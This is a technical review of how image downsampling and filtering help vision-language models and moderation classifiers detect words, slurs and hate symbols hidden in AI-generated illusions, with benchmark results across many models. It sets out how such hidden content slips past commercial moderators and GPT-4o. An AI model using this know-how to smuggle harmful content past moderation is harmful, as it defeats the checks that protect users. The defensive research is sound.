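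Research on human reading gives a rough check on the lower limit. Oliva and colleagues cite a finding that noise hides letters most effectively at about 3 cycles per letter, which suggests that people rely heavily on that frequency band to identify letters. Eight characters side by side would need 24 cycles, and so at least 48 pixels, which is close to the 41 pixels calculated from stroke spacing. The same rule roughly fits the filter settings that Tu and colleagues found by trial and error. In their 1,000-pixel pictures, 3 cycles per letter is 5 cycles per image for a character 600 pixels wide and 20 for one 150 pixels wide. Their best cut-offs were 6 cycles per image for the largest characters and 25 for the smallest.

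The width of the range depends only on the ratio of *p* to *t*. In the example, the largest usable size is about three times the smallest. No size works unless *p* is larger than *t*. If the hidden strokes were 12 pixels apart in the same 16-pixel texture, keeping the strokes would take more than 171 pixels and losing the texture would take fewer than 128, so any size that removed the texture would also remove the word.

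This idealised calculation assumes a perfect low-pass filter and a single period each for the strokes and the texture. Real resampling kernels fade patterns gradually near the limit, and real strokes and textures have a spread of periods, so the range has no sharp cutoffs. This is consistent with the fixed-width tests by Liu and colleagues, where scores for hidden words were highest at 85 pixels and lower on both sides. Above the lower limit, the small image can represent the strokes, but a model may still be unable to read them.

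For a smaller image to reveal hidden characters, their strokes must also differ from their surroundings in average brightness or colour, because a strong reduction preserves only averages. One of IlluChar's artificial textures has vertical stripes of one width inside the characters and another outside. If the black and white stripes are equally wide within each area, both areas shrink to the same mid-grey and the characters disappear.

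Realistic scenes add another difficulty because they have large light and dark areas of their own, such as a bright sky above a dark street. These areas have periods at least as long as those of the hidden strokes, so shrinking the image enough to remove them would also remove the word. They may partly explain why hidden objects became harder to name at lower ControlNet weights, where the scene's own shading has more influence on the picture.

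## Does one fixed setting work for every model and image?

Shrinking an image can also make a model's answers worse. Chen and Soydaner tested Qwen2-VL-2B, the smallest model in its family, on HC-Bench's 112 pictures. It got 17.0% right on the original pictures and 2.7% when their long side was 64 pixels. It read 3 of the 56 hidden texts at either size, but the number of objects it named fell from 16 of 56 to none. The 7B and 72B versions had scored 98% and 100% with zoom-out in the SemVink study.

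Chen and Soydaner think such heavy shrinking leaves a small model too little information. However, the 7B and 72B versions turn a 64-pixel square into the same 4 tokens, so the token count can't be the whole explanation. The larger versions may be better at guessing an object from little evidence. The SemVink team may also have used larger copies, of up to 128 pixels. The 2B model might do better with those too, but this test used only 64-pixel copies. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a width of 64 pixels, it named 28.6% of the objects, so some are still recognizable at that size.

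The 2B model's score on the original pictures is also odd. It named 16 objects at full size, while the 7B and 72B versions tested in SemVink named two and one. A smaller model is unlikely to recognise objects better, so the prompts or the marking probably differed in practice, even though Chen and Soydaner adopted the SemVink prompts. Neither study separates hinted answers from unhinted ones, so part of the drop at 64 pixels could reflect how readily the model agrees with its user.

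As an alternative to shrinking, they asked about seven views of each picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, one showing joined-up outlines, one heavily blurred, and three made by splitting the picture into a foreground shape and a background. This scored 98.2%, but a picture counted as solved if any of the seven answers was right. If every view had the original's 17% chance of success, and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.83⁷, or 73%, of pictures. Real failures cluster on the hard pictures, which would lower that figure, so the views probably did help, though much of the gain is still due to the scoring.

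A moderator needs a single answer from the seven views. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the views with their own numerical settings and took the most common answer. On 84 of the HC-Bench pictures, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SemVink's question, this vote was right for 3.6% of the objects and 3.6% of the words, the same as with the originals alone. On 3,000 new pictures of hidden objects, at least one of the seven answers was right 45.1% of the time, but the vote was right only 19.4% of the time. Wrong answers differ from view to view, so a correct one seldom wins a majority. About a quarter of the votes were ties, which went to the earliest view in the list, and in 58.8% of cases the final answer was the one for the original picture.

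### Filtering images that hide hate

A fixed filter looks much better in tests that contain only harmful images. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion and a ControlNet, as HC-Bench does, to hide 23 slurs and hateful phrases and 39 images of hate symbols in scenes such as forests and deserts. Three annotators saw the message at once in 1,031 of the 1,860 resulting images and needed help, such as a blurred copy, to see it in another 540. These 1,571 images form the HatefulIllusion dataset.

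Six moderation classifiers mostly missed the hidden messages. The best, an open-source classifier called Q16, flagged 69.6% of the slurs and phrases and 84.6% of the symbols when they were shown openly, but 20.9% and 24.5% when they were hidden in a scene. Four commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each flagged under 2% of the hidden messages. They also did poorly on the open ones. Google's service flagged none of the openly shown slurs and phrases, so hiding alone can't explain its failure on the hidden messages.

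GPT-4o flagged every plainly visible message, but only 2.3% of the hidden slurs and phrases and 3.2% of the hidden symbols. Those figures are averages over three prompts, two of which told it to look for hidden patterns. A longer prompt told the models to blur the image, shrink it and raise its contrast before judging it, which they had no way to do. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.4% on both kinds of hidden content. The best result for any of the nine VLMs was 10.2%, by LLaVA-Next on slurs and phrases.

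Actually processing the images worked far better. Qu and colleagues tried transformations that remove detail (such as blurring and downscaling), change colour or contrast, or pick out edges. The best combination, a Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation, raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

That recipe doesn't carry over to every model and set of images. When Liu and colleagues used the same two steps with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model named 29.5% of hidden objects, compared with 34.8% with the blur alone. The best amount of blur also depended on whether the hidden content was objects or words. Doubling the blur's width barely changed the score for objects (34.3%) but cut the score for words from 59.8% to 39.2%. Someone who tuned the filter only on objects could therefore choose the wider blur and miss the loss of about a third of the readable words.

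### How a filter raises false alarms

Every image in Qu and colleagues' tests of these transformations was hateful. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving harmless images equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of harmful images flagged + share of harmless images passed) / 2.

Flagging everything scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as tossing a coin. A filter can catch more hateful images without improving moderation. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of hateful illusions and 5% of harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of (20 + 95) / 2, or 57.5%. After a filter brings out the hidden shapes, the classifier flags 80% of the hateful images but also 65% of the harmless ones. It catches four times as many hateful images, but its balanced accuracy is (80 + 35) / 2, which is still 57.5%.

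The harmless images in HatefulIllusion hide digits using the same technique as the hateful ones, so blurring makes a hidden 7 stand out as clearly as a hidden hate symbol. If the classifier responds to any bold shape, it will flag the harmless images too.

Chen and Soydaner measured balanced accuracy on a mixture of hateful and digit images. Fixed filters with no training reached at most about 60%. A classifier trained on the original view reached 79.5%, and their full system, which learns how much to rely on each of the seven views, reached 93.2%.

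The gap between 60% and 93.2% overstates the case against fixed filters, since only the better systems were trained. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained only on blurred images, but the results don't include one. The tests also didn't measure how often GPT-4o would flag a blurred digit, so its 70% detection rate could come with few false alarms or many.

### Letting the image decide the filter

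Chen and Soydaner's system, Adaptive View Retrieval, compares an upload with a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known slurs, symbols and digits. It makes the same seven views of the upload and of every template. A CLIP encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, and small trained networks adjust these lists. Another small network, the gate, looks at the upload's seven lists and gives each view a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The score for a template is then

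*S* = *τ* × (*α*₁*c*₁ + *α*₂*c*₂ + … + *α*₇*c*₇),

where *α*₁ is the weight of the first view, *c*₁ is the cosine similarity between the upload and the template in that view, and *τ* is a scaling factor. If the gate puts 0.8 on the blurred view and 0.2 on the foreground mask, a template that matches them at 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.5 before scaling. The template with the highest score identifies the hidden message. A separate component takes the weighted blend of the upload's views and decides whether the image is harmful.

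For slurs, the gate gave most of the weight to the blurred view. For clearly visible symbols, it split the weight between the blurred view and the foreground shapes, and it shifted weight towards the blurred view when the symbols were faint. A single blur would therefore suit slurs better than clear symbols.

The gate, which chooses weights for each image, may matter less than having several views. When Chen and Soydaner gave all seven views equal weight, balanced accuracy was still 89.1%. Using several views therefore accounts for most of the improvement over 79.5%, and the gate adds about four points. That gain is weak evidence that the gate helps, because the full system's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three training runs.

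The system made 58 errors on 1,170 test images, missing 41 hateful ones and flagging 17 harmless ones. The 1,170 probably combine the test sets of the three runs, because each run held back only 15% of the messages. The overall error rate was 5%, but the published detection rates imply that only about 180 of the images were harmless, so the system wrongly flagged around 9% of those. The harmless images were all digit illusions, so the rate for ordinary photographs could be different.

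Most of the misses were symbols, especially faint ones. In one example, the gate relied too heavily on the blurred view, and the system matched the symbol to a digit and let the image through. The step that separates foreground from background also failed on busy scenes, such as snow or textured clothing. A more basic limit is that the system can name only messages in its library. That may be enough for known slurs but not for spam web domains, since a spammer can register a new one every day.

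### When the model has already adapted

A filter can also hinder a model that has learned to work without it. Rostamkhani and colleagues (2025) built IllusoryVQA, a benchmark that hides digits, clothing and animals in natural-looking scenes. They fine-tuned CLIP on such images and tested it with and without a fixed Gaussian filter. Chen and Soydaner compare their own system with those results.

| Method | Digits (%) | Clothing (%) | Animals (%) |
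|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 91.8 | 83.9 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP with fixed filter | 91.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Adaptive View Retrieval | 96.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| People | 96.7 | 74.6 | 93.0 |

The filter lowered accuracy in all three categories, though only the 5.6-point loss on animals was large. Fine-tuning had presumably taught CLIP to use details that the filter removed.

Filtering had the opposite effect on models without that training. Peng and colleagues gave IllusoryVQA images to current general-purpose models and measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct answer. The rate can exceed 100% when a model adds many words. Filtering cut it from 190% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 120% to 65% for GPT-6 Astra. Whether to use a filter therefore depends on the model, even on the same benchmark.

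### ASCII art at ten sizes

Different ways of hiding a word also call for different image sizes. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*, Hua and West (2026) drew offensive words as large letters made from small characters. They used eight kinds of filler, including solid blocks, digits, emoji and cheerful English words, and rendered each picture at ten scales, from a tenth of full size to full size. They asked eight VLMs whether the image's emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral. They counted a negative answer as detecting the word, reasoning that nothing in the filler was offensive.

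Detection generally fell as the pictures grew, and the decline was statistically significant in 37 of the 62 testable combinations of model and filler. At full size the small characters are legible, and a model that reads "love" and "peace" may fail to detect the insult that those words are arranged to form. Shrinking the image blurs the small words but leaves the large one intact.

To find the size at which each model began to fail, Hua and West fitted a curve to its detection rate *p* at scale *r*:

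ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *br*.

Both sides of the equation are zero when *p* is 50%, so the threshold is *r* = −*a* / *b*. Where detection falls with size, a model should detect more than half of the words below this scale and less than half above it. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL had positive thresholds for all eight fillers. For Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small and Nemotron Nano, the threshold was negative even with solid blocks, the easiest filler overall. Since no image has a negative size, these models stayed below 50% at every scale. Size hardly affected detection by Grok 4.1 Fast.

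The filler mattered as much as the model. Over all models and sizes, the detection rate was 45.3% with solid blocks as filler and 6.2% with English words. With Chinese words, the ranking of the models depended on the scale. At a tenth of full size, the two Chinese-built models detected 69% of the offensive words and the other six detected 36%. At 80% of full size and above, the Chinese-built models detected none, while the others detected 11% to 13%. Hua and West suggest that models trained on more Chinese text are more easily distracted by it once it becomes legible, but this is a guess because the group contained only two Chinese-built models.

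The recommended defence is to shrink uploads to below the threshold of the model in use. This does not help users of models with no threshold, and the recommendation is based on a test of 20 words in each language. The test also had no harmless images, so a model that labels any murky block of characters unpleasant would be counted as having read the word. Shrinking might make such answers more common.

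### What current models find without help

Models could still barely read this kind of content in 2025. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) tested 12 models on images in which people, hair and other parts of a scene were arranged to spell a word. No model read more than 2.1% of these words, though people who knew to look for them read 95.75%. The models did much better when ordinary objects such as seashells spelled the word, reading between 29% and 91%. Words made by slightly darkening part of the image were nearly as hard as those in the scenes. Downsampling helped the three models it was tried on to read both the scene words and the darkened words. Adding random noise, which also disrupts fine texture, helped only with the scene words, probably because it also hides small differences in brightness.

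In 2026, Peng and colleagues tested newer models on their 1,076 real uploads and on HC-Bench's 56 text images. They gave the models the original image, a copy at one-eighth of its width and height, or a copy of 40 by 40 pixels. Upload scores measure how closely a transcription matches the correct text, with 100 for a perfect match. HC-Bench scores are the percentage of images read correctly.

| Model | Uploads: original | Uploads: one-eighth | Uploads: 40 × 40 | HC-Bench: original | HC-Bench: one-eighth | HC-Bench: 40 × 40 |
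|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 | 5.4 | 33.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 | 1.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on hidden text | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 | 44.6 | 46.4 | 19.6 |

Without special training, no model scored above 27 on the original uploads, while six people who transcribed them scored 98.6. Being larger didn't help, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 235-billion-parameter one. Language explains some of the ranking, because nearly all the uploads mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. Claude Opus 5 matched Qwen3.5-9B on the Latin letters but fell behind on the Chinese.

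On real uploads, a 40-pixel copy more than doubled the scores of Gemini and the two untrained Qwen models but halved Claude's. On HC-Bench, the one-eighth copy was at least as good as the 40-pixel one for every model. The images' original sizes may explain why the results differ between the two sets. The median upload becomes 400 tokens in Qwen3.5, equivalent to a square about 640 pixels wide, so a one-eighth copy is about 80 pixels wide. HC-Bench images measure up to 1,440 pixels, so their one-eighth copies measure up to 180. Shrinking them all to 40 pixels probably merges strokes that the one-eighth copies keep.

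The models also failed in different ways. With the original uploads, Claude returned 437 empty answers and 307 wholly wrong transcriptions. With 40-pixel copies, it returned 162 empty answers and 607 wrong transcriptions. Shrinking the images apparently helped it detect the text but not read it. Of GPT-6 Astra's 974 failures on 40-pixel copies, 750 were replies that it couldn't read or view the image. Some of these may be refusals to attempt a tiny picture, which a different prompt might prevent, so its low scores don't reliably measure what it can see.

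The HC-Bench results also cast doubt on the much higher scores in the SemVink study. Two people who were allowed to squint read an average of only 35.7% of HC-Bench's hidden texts, and Gemini came close to that with one-eighth copies. Every model in the SemVink study scored above 90%, but hints that contained the answer may have raised those scores.

Shrinking images can hurt a model that has learned to read the originals, as the last row of the table shows. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a second copy of itself that also received a shrunken image and the correct transcription. After training, the model needed only the original, and shrinking uploads to one-eighth cut its score from 88.6 to 49.6. A moderation service that had added a shrinking step for the old model would need to remove it for the new one.

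All these models answered from the one image they received. A model that can run image tools could make its own smaller copies, but it would first need a reason to. When Peng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra what was written in an uploaded image with a hidden web address, all three replied that it contained no text. *VACoT* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to transform images while it works out an answer. The model did well on AdvOCR, a set of difficult real-world text images introduced in the same paper. Leading models failed on these images without such processing.

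Even a model with these tools may have to try more than one size. On AdvOCR, GPT-6 Astra read 11.1% of the original images in Peng and colleagues' tests, none of the one-eighth copies and 44.4% of the 40-pixel ones. A model that stopped after trying the one-eighth copies would have concluded that shrinking was useless. The test was probably small, though, since the scores are all multiples of 3.7%, which suggests that it had only 27 images.

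## When does shrinking destroy the detail a model needs?

The eleven models in the SemVink study still gave 30 wrong answers on HC-Bench after the images were shrunk, of which 18 were on hidden text and 12 on hidden objects. Li and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to merged strokes, as in some Chinese characters, and to rare objects without a distinctive outline, such as Cologne Cathedral. They also think that smaller models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B handle extreme shrinking less well.

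Over-scaling means shrinking an image so far that the strokes or features needed for the answer merge or vanish. In the 1,024-pixel-wide "New York" picture, the strokes are about 50 pixels apart. When the picture is shrunk to 64 pixels wide, they are 3.1 pixels apart, still above the two-sample limit. At 32 pixels wide, they are 1.6 pixels apart, below the limit, and the letters blur into a grey band.

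Chinese characters reach the limit sooner because many of them pack more strokes into the same height. A capital E 256 pixels tall has three horizontal bars about 110 pixels apart, while a dense Chinese character of that height might have eight horizontal strokes about 34 pixels apart. In a 64-pixel copy, the spacing shrinks to 6.9 pixels for the E and 2.1 for the character. In a 32-pixel copy, the E's bars are still 3.4 pixels apart, but the character's strokes are only 1.1 pixels apart and can no longer be told apart. Li and colleagues accept that rare scripts may need their own sizes.

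The cathedral fails for a different reason. Its broad shape can survive the shrinking, but two tall spires on a wide base could also belong to a castle. A larger copy would keep more of the features that distinguish a cathedral, but also more of the carrier texture.

### An eye exam for models

Hidden words have to be large for people to see them. Ordinary text can be any size, so predicting whether a model can still read it after downsampling requires knowing how many pixels the model needs to read a letter. Vohra and Xu measured this with a test like an optician's letter chart.

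Each image in their test shows a random five-character code, printed in black on a small white label against a plain grey canvas. The codes use 22 letters and digits, leaving out look-alikes such as O and 0, so a blind guess would be right about once in five million times. A thick red ring around the label makes it easy to find even after heavy shrinking. The capitals come in ten heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, and the canvas comes in four sizes, from 1,024 by 768 pixels to 8,000 by 6,000. Each combination has 20 codes, which gives 800 images per model at each setting.

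For each canvas, Vohra and Xu fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of codes that a model read exactly. The readable size is the letter height at which the curve crosses 50%.

The larger canvases test the services as well as the models, because most services shrink large images before the model receives them.

| Service and setting | Limit | Width at which a 4,000 × 3,000 photo arrives |
|---|---|---|
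| Claude, native | 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 |
| Claude, standard (older models) | 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 tokens | 1,270 |
| Gemini, low | 280 tokens | about 1,300 |
| Gemini, high (same as default) | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | about 3,400 |
| OpenAI, auto (default) | no shrinking, but rejects images above 30,000 squares of 32 pixels | 4,000 |
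| OpenAI, high | 2,500 squares of 32 pixels | 1,824 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | 4,000 |

Google doesn't publish how many pixels a Gemini token covers, so Vohra and Xu estimated the Gemini widths from what the model could read. For the other services, they checked the published or measured rules against the token counts each service reported.

The next table gives the readable size in pixels of the original image, for a selection of the settings tested.

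| Model and setting | 1,024 canvas | 2,048 canvas | 4,096 canvas | 8,000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, standard | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
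| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, auto | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Sonnet needed letters 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest canvas and 12.0 pixels tall on the largest. Sol's default setting does not resize images, and the smallest letters it could read stayed at 6 pixels or less until the service rejected the largest canvas. For a photo from an 8K camera, which is 7,680 pixels wide, Vohra and Xu predict that OpenAI's models would reject the image and the others would need letters 10 to 13 pixels tall at default settings.

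### Letter height in tokens

If shrinking alone sets the limit, letters that reach the model at the same height should be equally easy to read, whatever canvas they started on. Vohra and Xu tested this by measuring letters in tokens:

height in tokens = *h* / (*s* × *t*),

where *h* is the letter's original height in pixels, *s* is how many times the service reduces the image's width, and *t* is the width of a token in pixels. Haiku's tokens are 28 pixels wide. On the smallest canvas nothing shrinks, so its readable size of 4.7 pixels is 4.7 / 28, or 0.17 tokens. The 8,000-pixel canvas arrives 2,212 pixels wide, which makes *s* about 3.6, so 14.4 pixels becomes 14.4 / (3.6 × 28), or 0.14 tokens. The two sizes differ threefold in original pixels but by less than a fifth in tokens.

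A model passed the test if height in tokens fit its results clearly better than height in pixels, and if its readable sizes in tokens agreed within 25% across the canvases. The first condition held wherever a service shrinks images, but only Haiku, at both settings, and Luna, at its high setting, also met the second. Sonnet and Sol came close, with largest readable sizes 25% to 40% above their smallest. These outcomes depend partly on how the curves were fitted, and small changes to the method can change whether Haiku passes at its native setting.

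Comparing Claude's two settings gives a more direct check. On the two largest canvases, the native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one, so letters should need to be 1.74 times taller to be readable at the standard setting. On the 8,000-pixel canvas, the measured ratio of letter heights was close to this prediction, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel canvas, it was only about 1.55 for both models.

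Gemini clearly fails the test. At the high setting, Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 tokens tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 tokens tall on the largest, so a token from a large image must carry more detail. The results fit better if Flash shrinks large images to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at this setting, and encodes a patch 60 to 70 pixels square in each token. An estimate based on Gemini's token count would therefore understate what it can read.

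Small letters apparently become harder for Qwen3.8 to read when more blank space surrounds them. Its host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the letter size the model needs rises from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them, so shrinking can't explain why it fails.

For the other models, the results give a rough way to predict what zoom-out will erase. If a model can read capitals only when they are at least about 4.2 pixels tall in the image it receives, then capitals in a 1,024-pixel picture that will be shrunk to 64 pixels must start out 16 times taller, at about 67 pixels. For a 128-pixel result the minimum is about 34 pixels, and for a 32-pixel result it is about 134. These figures are extrapolated from larger images, since the exam had no canvas under 1,024 pixels.

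They are also close to a best case, because the codes are sharp and high in contrast. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) tested models on clean and degraded text. On computer-generated letter charts, most of the models still read at least 90% of characters correctly at a height of about 5 pixels, which agrees well with the eye exam. For the degraded text, volunteers filmed packaging, books and other objects while walking backwards, so the same words went from legible to illegible. Accuracy on this text began to fall at a height of about 20 pixels. Motion blur, poor focus and video compression had already removed some of the detail that a sharp letter of that height would have. By this measure, text in a typical phone video would have to be about 320 pixels tall to be reduced sixteenfold without some loss of accuracy.

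### Small objects in real photographs

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. The questions came from three public benchmarks and covered everyday scenes and images from satellites and monitoring cameras. Every question had an extra option saying that the image didn't show enough detail, and choosing it counted as wrong.

They sent the model each photo whole, and then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Each tile shows a small part of the scene with more of its detail intact, which is the opposite of zoom-out. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photo, where the whole photo had probably lost the detail. An answer counts as confident if the model gave it a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

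| Model | Whole photo (%) | Up to nine tiles (%) | Detail lost: said it couldn't tell (%) | Detail lost: confident wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 53 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 52 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 57 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | – | – |
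| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | – | – | – |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. The larger gains for OpenAI's models are weak evidence of how well those models see detail, because the default setting rejected 215 of the photos sent whole and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. Sol scored 79.0% on the 386 photos that the service accepted.

When Claude missed a detail lost in shrinking, it usually either answered that it couldn't tell or gave a low confidence. A program that sent the whole photo first, and sent tiles only after an unsure reply, scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles. Gemini showed no sign of uncertainty in nearly half of the cases where it missed a lost detail. Some of these misses will be due to chance, since 8 to 37 answers per model were right with the whole photo but wrong with tiles.

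The models acknowledged failure more often in the eye exam. When the codes were less than half the readable size, no model read any of them, and the models seldom claimed to have done so. Vohra and Xu believe the format explains much of the difference, because a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. A moderation prompt with the options "safe" and "unsafe" has the same weakness, so a model may well answer confidently from a downsampled copy that no longer shows the evidence.

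### Details that arrive but go unnoticed

Tiles also helped when no detail had been lost. Claude receives 304 of the 601 photos at full size, and tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on those photos. On the 297 photos that Claude's service shrinks, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. Shrinking therefore seems to explain most of Sonnet's gain on the shrunken photos, but much less of Haiku's.

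A rule based on letter size fails for the same reason. Vohra and Xu tried sending a photo whole if a letter 16 pixels tall would still be readable in it, and splitting it into tiles otherwise. Under this rule, at least 96% of photos went whole to Claude and Gemini, and scores were 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. In the one benchmark that marks its targets, the typical target was 36 pixels across, well above 16, and tiles still added 8 to 18 points. Answering a question about an object evidently takes more pixels than reading a printed letter.

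Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated details that shrinking had erased from details that the model had received but not used. They gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pictures with a seventeenth of the original pixels, or about a quarter of the width. They kept the questions that a model got wrong from the shrunken picture alone but right when it also saw the relevant region cut from the original. For those questions, they then replaced the cutout with the same region cut from the *shrunken* picture and enlarged, which adds tokens but no information.

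Enlarging the region fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the benchmark and model, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. In one example, a small object's purple colour was visible in the shrunken picture, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colour only after the team enlarged the region eightfold. Only 23% to 50% of the errors needed pixels from the original to be fixed. When the first picture had a quarter of the original pixels, that share fell to between 12% and 23%.

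Zoom-out shrinks images much further, so these results don't mean that most detail survives it. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels wide to 64 leaves one pixel in 256. Ge and colleagues found that the odds that such an error needed the original pixels rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 with each further halving of the pixel count. If that trend continued, 59% to 86% of these errors would need them at zoom-out sizes, though the experiment didn't shrink images nearly that much.

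Shrinking can also leave an object smaller than a single token. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) describes a sheet 11,236 pixels wide, sent whole to a model that accepts 2,500 tokens. One of the 23 objects to find on it spans only 0.4 tokens per side, although it must be about 74 pixels wide in the original. To find small objects, the paper advises readers to "never zoom out" and to overlap the pieces by one object when splitting an image. This conflicts with SemVink's advice because more tokens help a model find a small object, whereas SemVink's target is a hidden word that fills the picture and is easier to read with less texture.

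### Errors from a change of size alone

A wrong answer after resizing doesn't prove that the resizing removed detail. Schild and de Melo tested ten open models on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks after enlarging the images, either by interpolating them to as much as six times their size or by placing them on a larger white canvas. Neither method removes detail, but many answers changed. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, among the steadiest of the models, lost about 14% of its originally correct answers on average.

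Some errors also disappeared. Llama 3.2 got about half of the questions wrong at the original size, but it got all but 11.4% of them right in at least one version. Many of these recoveries may be luck, since a model that guesses differently on each version will sometimes be right.

Schild and de Melo found that padding an image in one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, while padding it in both directions lowered it by at most about 10%. They had suspected that blank space dilutes a model's attention by adding tokens that carry no information, but if that were the main problem, padding in both directions should do more harm because it adds more tokens. The long, thin shape of the canvas apparently did more damage than the blank tokens, probably because it gave the image tokens positions that were rare in training. Zoom-out keeps an image's proportions, so it should avoid this problem,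 but it still moves the patch boundaries.

A changed answer is therefore weak evidence for a defender in either direction. If a moderator's model reports "no text" for a full-size image but reads a word in a smaller copy, the image may contain hidden content, or the model may answer differently whenever the size changes.

### Why resolution sometimes hardly matters

In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) concluded that lower resolution doesn't hurt reading at all. They turned text from standard question sets into images of A4 pages in 12-point Arial and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash at resolutions from 72 to 300 pixels per inch. Its scores barely changed. According to their blog post about the benchmark, *TIL* (2025), a page measured 2,481 by 3,507 pixels at the highest resolution and 595 by 841 at the lowest, where it looked "pretty blurry" to a person.

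Two other benchmarks found large losses. *Fico* (Tu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on images of long, dense documents and found that performance dropped sharply at lower resolutions or when the text was packed more tightly. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shrank the images for 1,200 varied questions to twelve sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the long side down to 112. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 36.2%, and GPT-4o's from 56.7% to 42.3%.

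Letter size explains much of the disagreement. At 72 pixels per inch, 12-point type is 12 pixels high from the top of the tallest letters to the bottom of the lowest, with a little space to spare. Arial capitals are about 8.6 pixels tall. Current models can read half of all random codes at about half that height, or 4.2 pixels, so even the lowest-resolution pages in ReadBench were probably above this limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model and may need larger letters, but Tang and Shin found that even GPT-4o, from 2024, read clean text well down to 7.2 pixels. Clavié and Brand would have had to lower ReadBench's resolution to about 35 pixels per inch to reach 4.2 pixels.

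*VISTA-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares how well models answer questions given as plain text and as pictures of text. For GLM-4.1V-9B, the gap between the two nearly vanished when the letters were large.

How much detail a model needs also depends on the task. Res-Bench sorts its questions into six types and fits a straight line to the models' scores on each. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, the line for coarse perception (questions about the scene as a whole) rises only from 72% to 74%, while the line for reading text rises from 30% to 76%. The straight line understates how suddenly reading fails, because the actual scores collapse below a certain size and level off above it.

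The Fico team likewise found that low resolution harmed question answering about a document less than transcription, since fine details disappear before the general meaning. A reader who misses a few words can often infer them from the rest of the sentence. This is possible in ReadBench, where the questions are about ordinary prose, but not with Vohra and Xu's random codes.

Average scores on general benchmarks can make shrinking look safer than it is. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* reports that, on several popular benchmarks, simply shrinking images beat many advanced methods for reducing the number of image tokens. The paper attributes this result to the many benchmark questions that don't test fine detail.

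Enlarging a shrunken image restores little of the lost detail. In Res-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL scored 44.5% on 224-pixel images and 53.2% on 448-pixel ones. Doubling the size of the 224-pixel images with an AI upscaler raised the score to 47.3%, recovering about a third of the difference. Padding the 224-pixel images with blank space to various sizes raised it by at most 0.8 points.

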